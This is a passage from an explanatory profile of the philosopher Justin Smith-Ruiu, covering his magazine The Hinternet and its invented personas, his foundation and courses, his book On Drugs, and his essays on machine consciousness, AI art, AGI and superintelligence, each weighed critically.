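The oil is a comic version of Leibniz's mill. An engineer could watch it drip onto the fibres and still not see why anything should be funny. The machine doesn't understand itself any better, since it knows that nobody ever built a "love cartridge" and yet says it loves its owner. Readers can't tell whether it does, because they have only its word, which comes from a man impersonating a machine. An essayist could simply say that a fluent report of a feeling does not prove that anyone has the feeling. The story improves on that because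 its readers have probably begun to pity the machine before they remember this, and so they learn how easily such a report affects them.

### Which statements are his?

The method can also confuse readers. From March to November 2024 Smith-Ruiu ran a serial called *Bun*, in which his invented staff try to replace him with a robot that imitates his writing. The robot, "Justin Smith-Robot", published one instalment under his own byline. Smith-Ruiu ended the serial with a piece explaining its terms and pseudonyms, and complained about having to write it because many readers could understand nothing in a text beyond its most literal meaning. This seems a little unfair, because he also publishes straightforward political essays in the same place and under the same name.

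Later pieces are no easier to classify. The Hinternet's *The Nest*, from May 2025, opens with an announcement that it is "an entirely AI-generated text", published because "JSR" had writer's block. If that is false, he may have written all of it himself. That month the editors also introduced *The Replacement Agency* as something he had forwarded without comment, which "might or might not be intended as a short story". The uncertainty extends to people who write about him. LaTorre's profile has a preface by someone who says he has merely borrowed LaTorre's byline. Oppenheimer, who interviewed both men on his podcast *Eminent Americans*, jokingly wondered whether LaTorre existed.

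How much this matters depends on what a reader wants to know. One can weigh the editorial board's case against state control of the internet without knowing which editor wrote it, since an argument's quality doesn't depend on who makes it. It is much riskier to rely on a character's statements for what Smith-Ruiu believes or what has happened to him. His syllabuses and legal notices are safer evidence than anything involving Hélène Le Goff.

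### A prize and a school

Since 2025 he has also used The Hinternet to build fairly traditional institutions. In March of that year the magazine announced a $10,000 prize for the best essay on how "current and emerging technologies" could help "to secure perpetual peace". In the announcement, *Digital Plowshares*, the editors called themselves "children of the Enlightenment". Their prize followed the example of eighteenth-century learned academies, which set questions for the public. Rousseau made his name by answering one. Philosophers of the period also wrote about perpetual peace. Leibniz commented on the abbé de Saint-Pierre's plan for it, and Kant published his own in 1795.

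The contest was open to specialists and non-specialists. According to the call on ArtConnect, a website for artists, entries had to be between 2,000 and 10,000 words and contain no identifying information, so that the judges would not know who wrote them. The organizers acknowledged that technology and warfare have advanced together, and they ruled out proposals for keeping the peace that excessively compromised human freedom. The winner was Carlyn Zwarenstein, a science journalist in Toronto who wrote *On Opium* (2021). The magazine published her essay in December 2025, and Smith-Ruiu interviewed her.

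The Hinternet Foundation took longer to set up. In September 2025 Smith-Ruiu still described its status as "pending", a word he said his lawyers had made him add. By the following spring, the foundation's *Whither the Humanities?* (2026) described it as a California-registered 501(c)(3) educational nonprofit. This American tax status, for charities and educational bodies, lets donors deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

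The Hinternet Foundation planned its first summer school, *Whither the Humanities?*, as six online sessions in August 2026. A donation made it free, and the foundation limited it to 15 people. The reading list ran from Petrarch to Ignatius of Loyola's *Spiritual Exercises*. Smith-Ruiu also invited participants to keep a record of how they used large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text, such as those behind ChatGPT) and to reflect on what the models were good for.

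The Hinternet Foundation announced that Smith-Ruiu would teach its first paid course from 1 October to 12 November 2026, with 12 to 15 places at $250 each. The subject was the Voynich Manuscript, a fifteenth-century book in an undeciphered script, and Riverbank, a private laboratory near Chicago that the industrialist George Fabyan founded in 1909. Researchers at Riverbank worked on the mistaken theory that Francis Bacon had hidden secret messages in Shakespeare. Two of them, William and Elizebeth Friedman, became pioneers of American codebreaking, and the syllabus traces their influence to the National Security Agency and Silicon Valley. The last session is about where interpretation ends and invention begins. Smith-Ruiu had already experimented with that boundary by publishing "translations" of the manuscript in The Hinternet.

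A year and a half earlier, he had disowned his academic record in *The Death of the University*. His replacement for the university has no grades or entry requirements, and people who take the autumn course can become co-authors of a work the foundation publishes. Otherwise, the teaching is very traditional, because a dozen people read set texts with a professor.

### *On Drugs*

Smith-Ruiu was writing *On Drugs: Psychedelics, Philosophy, and the Nature of Reality* during the same years, and Liveright published it in 2025. Other writers applying philosophy to psychedelics have mostly focused on medicine and mental health, according to Nautilus' *Doing Science and Philosophy on Drugs*. Smith-Ruiu wants to know what the drugs might reveal "about the relationship between mind and the world", a phrase that Publishers Weekly's *On Drugs* quotes from the book.

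Smith-Ruiu treats altered states of mind as part of what a philosopher has to explain. Philosophers have usually trusted the sober mind. Descartes, for example, begins the *Meditations* by worrying that he might be dreaming, and he has to dispel that worry before he can know anything about the world outside him. On this view, altered states are only sources of error. In *Should philosophers take drugs*, an essay for UnHerd, Smith-Ruiu compares a psychedelic experience to falling in love or looking a wild animal in the eyes, as something that can belong to a full life. He does not extend this to every drug. While writing the book, he borrowed a distinction from R. C. Zaehner, a British scholar of religion, who held that mescaline awakens capacities and alcohol draws out instincts. Smith-Ruiu thinks it is a tragedy that society has a legitimate place only for alcohol.

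In the book, he describes himself as "neither an advocate nor an activist", which is slightly at odds with the UnHerd essay, where he says it would be good for everyone to have the opportunity to take psychedelics legally at some point.

The book joins this history to his own experiences as "an articulate guinea pig", a phrase from Penguin Random House's *On Drugs*. He writes in the first person partly to protest how marginal first-person reports are in modern science, which discourages researchers from experimenting on themselves. This was not always the case; William James, for example, inhaled nitrous oxide and wrote about how it affected his understanding of Hegel.

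Smith-Ruiu has a good case about experience itself. A scanner can detect that a drug has changed someone's brain activity, but the person still has to say what the change was like. Conclusions about reality are much harder to support. People on psychedelics often feel certain that they are seeing how things truly are, but if the drug produces the certainty, the certainty is poor evidence. Sober certainty depends on brain chemistry too, which is a reason to trust ordinary perception less but not to trust drugged perception more. The book also relies on the testimony of an author whose magazine describes itself as fictional.

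Book Marks' *On Drugs*, a collection of review excerpts, shows how far critics differed. One called it an "extraordinary book, whose riches I can only hint at", and thought Smith-Ruiu had found more in his experiences than his strait-laced colleagues dream of. Another found it "mind-stretching" but also "jarringly out of tune", and said that readers inclined to materialism could be forgiven for deciding that "heaven is in your mind". Smith-Ruiu, who had written in 2023 about his return to Catholicism, would not want to stop at that conclusion. But his reports cannot rule it out, because a heaven that existed only in the mind could look the same to the person having the vision.

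## What has he argued about artificial intelligence?

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, released edited conversations with the company's language model LaMDA and argued that it might be sentient and deserve legal protection. About a week later Smith-Ruiu replied with *No Minds Without Other Minds*, published in The Hinternet. He warned readers that he was writing outside his field, since he had published little on consciousness, and he relied mostly on subjects he knew better, such as animals, evolution and Leibniz.

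### Could a chatbot be conscious?

Smith-Ruiu argues that when Google's LaMDA talks about its feelings, this is not evidence that it is sentient, because engineers built it to talk like a person. LaMDA also falsely claimed to have sat in a classroom. He compares its statements to the words "Please don't burn me, I'm sentient!" written on a piece of paper that is about to go into the fireplace, which would be no reason to spare the paper. He agrees with the philosopher Ned Block that if fish are sentient, this is because of their neurobiology and not because of any ability to converse.

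He went further after talking to Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google researcher who is now on The Hinternet's masthead. Agüera y Arcas interested him in the idea that minds like ours are a product of social life. The human brain has tripled in size since our last common ancestor with other primates, six to eight million years ago, possibly because predicting what others were thinking gave people an advantage. As an example of such prediction, Smith-Ruiu imagines prehistoric sweethearts finishing each other's sentences.

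He also finds some support for the idea in his own experience. When he lies awake absorbed in the ceiling, he loses any sense of himself as the person looking at it. As soon as that sense returns, his awareness of other people, living and dead, returns too. If being a self depends on modelling other minds, a machine that learns to model them may be on a path to consciousness.

Smith-Ruiu then distinguishes sentience from consciousness, two terms that people often use interchangeably. For him, sentience is the ability to feel, and consciousness is having an idea of oneself as a unified self. An octopus can feel but lives mostly alone, so he considers it sentient but probably not conscious. He says LaMDA is definitely not sentient but might be conscious. However, he doubts that anything could be conscious without first being sentient, because in animals consciousness arrived late, as a way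 of unifying sensations they already had.

The octopus is a problem for this scheme. He writes that it surely has sensory experience, but that he is unsure whether there is anything it is like to be one. Pain is the standard example of a state that is like something for whoever has it, so if an octopus feels pain, there is something it is like to be an octopus. Its solitary life could at most suggest that it has no sense of itself. The difference between feeling something and having a sense of oneself matters for machines too, because people who worry about the welfare of AI systems mostly want to know whether those systems can suffer, and skill at modelling other minds wouldn't show whether they can.

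Smith-Ruiu had explained "conscious" as knowing that comes with an idea of oneself. A reader noted in the comments that the Latin *conscius* seems originally to have meant someone who shares knowledge with another person, often an accomplice. This history would have suited his social theory better than the one he gave, although a word's origin proves nothing about minds.

He ends up mostly sceptical about machine consciousness. He argues that our ancestors learned to read other minds because they feared other animals, or wanted to eat them, mate with them or cuddle them, and that LaMDA has no such fears or desires. Still, he allows that a machine could in principle become conscious in some way he can't imagine.

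Smith-Ruiu later published his "vain and maddening" dialogues with GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Microsoft had put into its Bing search engine. Several readers urged him to treat such systems as if they were truly rational. In The Hinternet's *Cull the Robo-Dogs, Cherish the Dirt-Clods*, he compares their advice to Leibniz's suggestion in 1704 that a priest who was unsure whether a wild child found in the woods was human could say, "If you are human, I baptize you." If the child was not human, the words would have no effect.

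### Art made with machines

Smith-Ruiu was more relaxed about whether a machine's pictures can be art. *The philistine war on AI art* (UnHerd, 2023) discusses image generators such as DALL·E 2, which make pictures from written prompts. He expects people to say they could have done it too, as they have said of urinals and all-white canvases in galleries. He says the simplest answer is "Yes, but you didn't". He thinks artistic genius has little to do with technical skill and a great deal to do with who does something and when. In his view, Jimi Hendrix setting fire to his guitar was genius, but a suburban teenager doing the same in his parents' garage in 1967 was an idiot.

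He thinks the new part is that people have given up some control. A preset on a pocket keyboard always plays the same tune, but two people can type the same prompt and get different pictures. He compares this to a Turkish fortune-teller whose rabbit sniffs out one of several folded papers. Nobody can say exactly why the rabbit chooses a particular paper, but a good fortune-teller knows how to handle the rabbit.

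In 2022 a website described his photograph and mentioned Christopher Walken. He dismisses this as text designed to get retweets. He then imagines an art fair in Vladivostok in 2030, where an artist studies each visitor, secretly enters some keywords and produces a portrait that is beastly but true. This would impress him. But a perceptive human being chooses the keywords, so the example doesn't show what the machine could do alone.

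Smith-Ruiu calls the question of whether AI output really counts as art an empty one. He compares it to asking whether a hamburger can be breakfast, since breakfast is whatever people say it is. He predicts that AI art will come, with occasional flashes of genius among a great deal of rubbish, and says he isn't looking forward to it. Two years later he argued that people can also apply the label "AGI" as they like, but he no longer thought the choice was harmless.

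### From Karakalpak to cows

Several AI companies say their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI). In March 2025 Smith-Ruiu asked ChatGPT what AGI meant and received a familiar definition, a system "capable of performing any intellectual task that a human can do". In "'AGI' Is Impossible", published that month in The Hinternet, he takes the word "any" literally.

He begins with languages. ChatGPT was very good at helping him with Russian and Latin but bad at Karakalpak, a Turkic language that about 870,000 people speak, mainly in Uzbekistan. It either repeated what he had just told it or gave him Turkish examples as though they were Karakalpak. He argues that because speaking Karakalpak is an intellectual task that humans can do, ChatGPT was not yet AGI.

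That is only a gap in the training data, and he expected AI to be able to analyse a well-written Karakalpak sentence by 2027, so he turns to a smaller example. Karakalpak shades into the neighbouring languages, and there could easily be a village whose speech nobody has classified as Karakalpak or as anything else. Speaking it is also a human task. A defender of AGI may say that engineers could quickly adapt the system to the village's speech. Smith-Ruiu replies that infinitely many such adaptations will always remain, and that by this standard a system that knew only English would already be AGI, because engineers could adapt it to Russian. He thinks Russian seems more important than the village's speech only for political reasons, because it has an empire, dictionaries and schools behind it, and that a task is no more real because more people perform it.

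He then turns from the village to the family. Five-year-old twin boys riding in a car start calling cows "bows" and discover that this delights their mother. Two lovers say "cleepy" for "sleepy" as they fall asleep. A translator might render the lovers' phrase as "I'm sleepy, and I love you", but this spoils it, because a touch or a breath could have conveyed the second half. Smith-Ruiu calls such signals metacommunication, a term he takes from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. They set the terms of an exchange rather than state a fact, as when someone uses a playful tone to signal "this is play".

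Smith-Ruiu suspects that most language works like this. He draws on a theory that speech developed from grooming, as a way for primates to maintain bonds at a distance. If that is roughly right, contracts and meeting minutes are late by-products of an ability that evolved for sharing feelings. AI companies train their systems on such documents, and so miss what language mainly is. Most of what people want to do has no name and solves no problem, so nobody could list it and check whether a machine can do it.

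He concludes that AGI is either unattainable or an arbitrary "call", made by people who have decided which human activities count. He finds the politics of that decision ugly, because it discards whatever is local, intimate or odd. He allows one exception, in which everyone has neural implants that transmit to an AI system. The system would then learn the rules of each private game as soon as the players did and could join in, which would make AGI possible. He thinks this would be the worst outcome, since a constant third party would weaken or destroy the bonds that the games exist to create.

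### Does the impossibility claim survive?

Readers objected, and Smith-Ruiu answered them in a second essay in The Hinternet. He conceded that defenders of AGI mean a system "capable in principle of learning" any intellectual task a human could do, and had never meant one that already knows everything people do. Such a system would only have to work out Karakalpak when it encountered the language, as a human linguist might, and wouldn't need to know it in advance. He accepted that the same was true of the private language of a single bedroom.

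This removes most of the original argument. The regress of villages works only if engineers have to adapt the system each time. If the system can learn a village's speech by listening, the number of villages doesn't matter, and it really differs from a system that knows only English until someone retrains it. No human being speaks every language either, so on the first definition no person would have general intelligence.

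The example of the twins doesn't support the argument. A babysitter who has never met them doesn't know what "bow" means, but she can learn the joke in a minute by watching their mother, and the essay doesn't explain why a machine with a camera couldn't do the same. The exception for neural implants weakens the argument further, because if enough data would let AI join in, then the obstacle is a lack of data. Smith-Ruiu could insist that a machine would only be imitating the joke, because it wouldn't enjoy annoying anyone's mother. That may well be true, but it is a claim about feeling, which brings him back to the question he left open in 2022.

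He also admitted that he had let the word "intellectual" drop out. His definition covered intellectual tasks, but his best examples were about love and mischief. He chose to "double down", writing that human beings do not wish to perform intellectual tasks, but to become famous, to have sex, or to prove an abusive stepfather wrong. He points to Aaryan Shukla, a boy who won a world competition for adding four-digit numbers at speed while visibly full of nerves and joy.

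This describes Shukla well, but a calculator still gets the sum right. A commenter on The Hinternet argued that what matters about AGI is what the systems can do, and that people can always add some human-specific criterion to exclude machines. Software's lack of an endocrine system won't matter to an employer deciding whether to replace an accountant. The impossibility claim therefore holds only if "task" includes having human feelings and relationships, and hardly anyone who predicts AGI uses the word that way.

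Smith-Ruiu partly anticipated this. In the first essay he worried less that people overestimate machines than that they undersell what humans do. He thinks a generation is growing up believing that machines can do, or soon will do, everything people can. He says these people have accepted a picture of themselves as information systems, and may surrender to machines that have not beaten them at what matters. In the reply he adds that the vagueness of "AGI" is ideological. He argues that the term includes the office worker filling in spreadsheets but leaves out the Malagasy healer preparing secret potions, and that it suits the technology industry to treat intelligence as little more than the power to get things done.

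The warning doesn't depend on AGI being impossible, and would be more urgent if AGI were close. But he offers no evidence of how many young people think of themselves in this way, and the belief he cites doesn't prove that they do. Someone can expect machines to outperform people at every job and still think that friendship is the point of life. The same commenter observed that technology executives tend to promise a future in which AI does the work and people spend more time with each other. The executives may be insincere, but they don't publicly claim that human beings are only information systems.

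### Who is becoming superintelligent?

Three months after the AGI essay, he sounded far more enthusiastic. In *AI Is Making Us Smarter*, Smith-Ruiu (2025) describes the present as the most significant cognitive revolution in the history of the species. He believes that talking with AI helps him absorb much more learning into his own brain, where it joins everything else he knows, and doesn't just let him look things up quickly on his phone. To support this, he gave paying subscribers well over 500 pages of transcripts from one month of exchanges with ChatGPT and its Chinese rival DeepSeek.

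The transcripts show how much he asked, but to find out how much he retained, he would have to try explaining it without the machines. People easily mistake a fluent explanation on a screen for their own understanding. The essay's subtitle, "Or Is It Just Me?", suggests that he knew his case might not be typical. He also brought unusual knowledge to these conversations, including Latin, Russian and decades of reading, so he could notice when an answer was wrong.

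Smith-Ruiu also makes a stronger claim in the essay, that the notion of "superintelligence" is not coherent "in the least" if one considers the machines apart from the people interacting with them. The term usually means an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field, which is how Nick Bostrom uses it. Smith-Ruiu thinks the word does refer to something real, but that the users are becoming superintelligent, not the machines.

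This view is hard to reconcile with a machine that solves a famous open problem in mathematics with no human input while it works, because the intelligence that found the proof could hardly belong to a user.

Smith-Ruiu could reply that people built the machine and made the problem famous. But teachers also train mathematicians, who mostly work on problems that others made famous, and nobody concludes that a mathematician's intelligence makes no sense apart from her teachers. A single proof would not amount to superintelligence, but a machine that got results like this in nearly every field without help would, and an idea that can be stated so plainly is not incoherent. His claim about users holds up better, because anyone who studied the proof could learn something that no human had worked out.

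### Writing with machines

In December 2025 The Hinternet published *Beyond Interpassivity*, a defence of machine-aided writing, under the name of its invented robot. Smith-Robot (2025) admits that the magazine has passed off AI-generated text as human, but says that it more often presents human writing as a machine's, which takes longer and usually gives better results. The robot argues that all that matters is whether a text will "challenge, puzzle, delight, or inspire" its reader, however it was made. It predicts that hybrid writing will soon be normal and that critics will develop standards for it as serious as those for any other art.

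The byline makes it risky to treat all of this as Smith-Ruiu's own opinion. If it is, it conflicts with what he wrote about art in 2023. His answer to the philistine who says he could have made the work himself was "Yes, but you didn't", and he argued that Winston Churchill's joke on being served champagne after a bad dinner ("Finally, something warm") would fall flat from almost anyone else. On that view, a work's origin is part of what makes it good. "I'm cleepy" depends on its speaker even more. A reader can enjoy a story without knowing who or what wrote it, but it matters who wrote a love letter or a memoir.

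The main 2026 statement on AI from his magazine, The Hinternet, is much gloomier. In *A Third Way for the Humanities*, published in March, the editors call generative AI the "final, decisive blow" to the humanities in universities. They put most of the blame on older causes, above all administrators who turn universities into business schools, and professors who teach students to despise a tradition they have never read. The Hinternet credits the declaration to its editorial board, but a text with the same opening has also appeared under Smith-Ruiu's name alone in Times Higher Education. It introduced him as a professor at Université Paris Cité, so he apparently still works for the kind of institution whose collapse he describes.

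Smith-Ruiu's claims that AI could make one professor superintelligent and end his profession are compatible if AI benefits people who already know a lot and lets others avoid learning. But he would then have to give up the "we" in his title.

### Catastrophe, alignment and the law

In his two AGI essays, Smith-Ruiu stresses the danger of a change in how people see themselves. He writes that this change has positioned humanity "perfectly for a machine takeover", by which he means that people who value only what machines can do will have nothing left to call their own. In these essays he doesn't discuss whether an AI system could cause a catastrophe, how developers might make one reliably pursue the goals they intend, or what the law should require of AI companies.

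Elsewhere he touches on these subjects only indirectly. In *Neo-Utilitarians Are Utter Philistines*, Smith-Ruiu (2024) says that Sam Bankman-Fried, the imprisoned founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, helped bring about a world of "fully automated tech feudalism". This complaint is about who holds power and leaves open how dangerous the technology itself might be. In the 2026 declaration, the editors dismiss university programmes in AI ethics as "oxymoronic whitewashing schemes" that donors demand. They don't examine what any of these programmes teaches, and a programme with a compromised donor could still do useful work.

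In 2022 he opposed state control of the internet, but he was writing mainly about social media, so this doesn't show what he thinks about rules for AI developers. The AGI essays are only part of what he has published on AI. The Hinternet's list of 2025 posts also includes "ChatGPT-5: A Review" and "AI Psychosis!"
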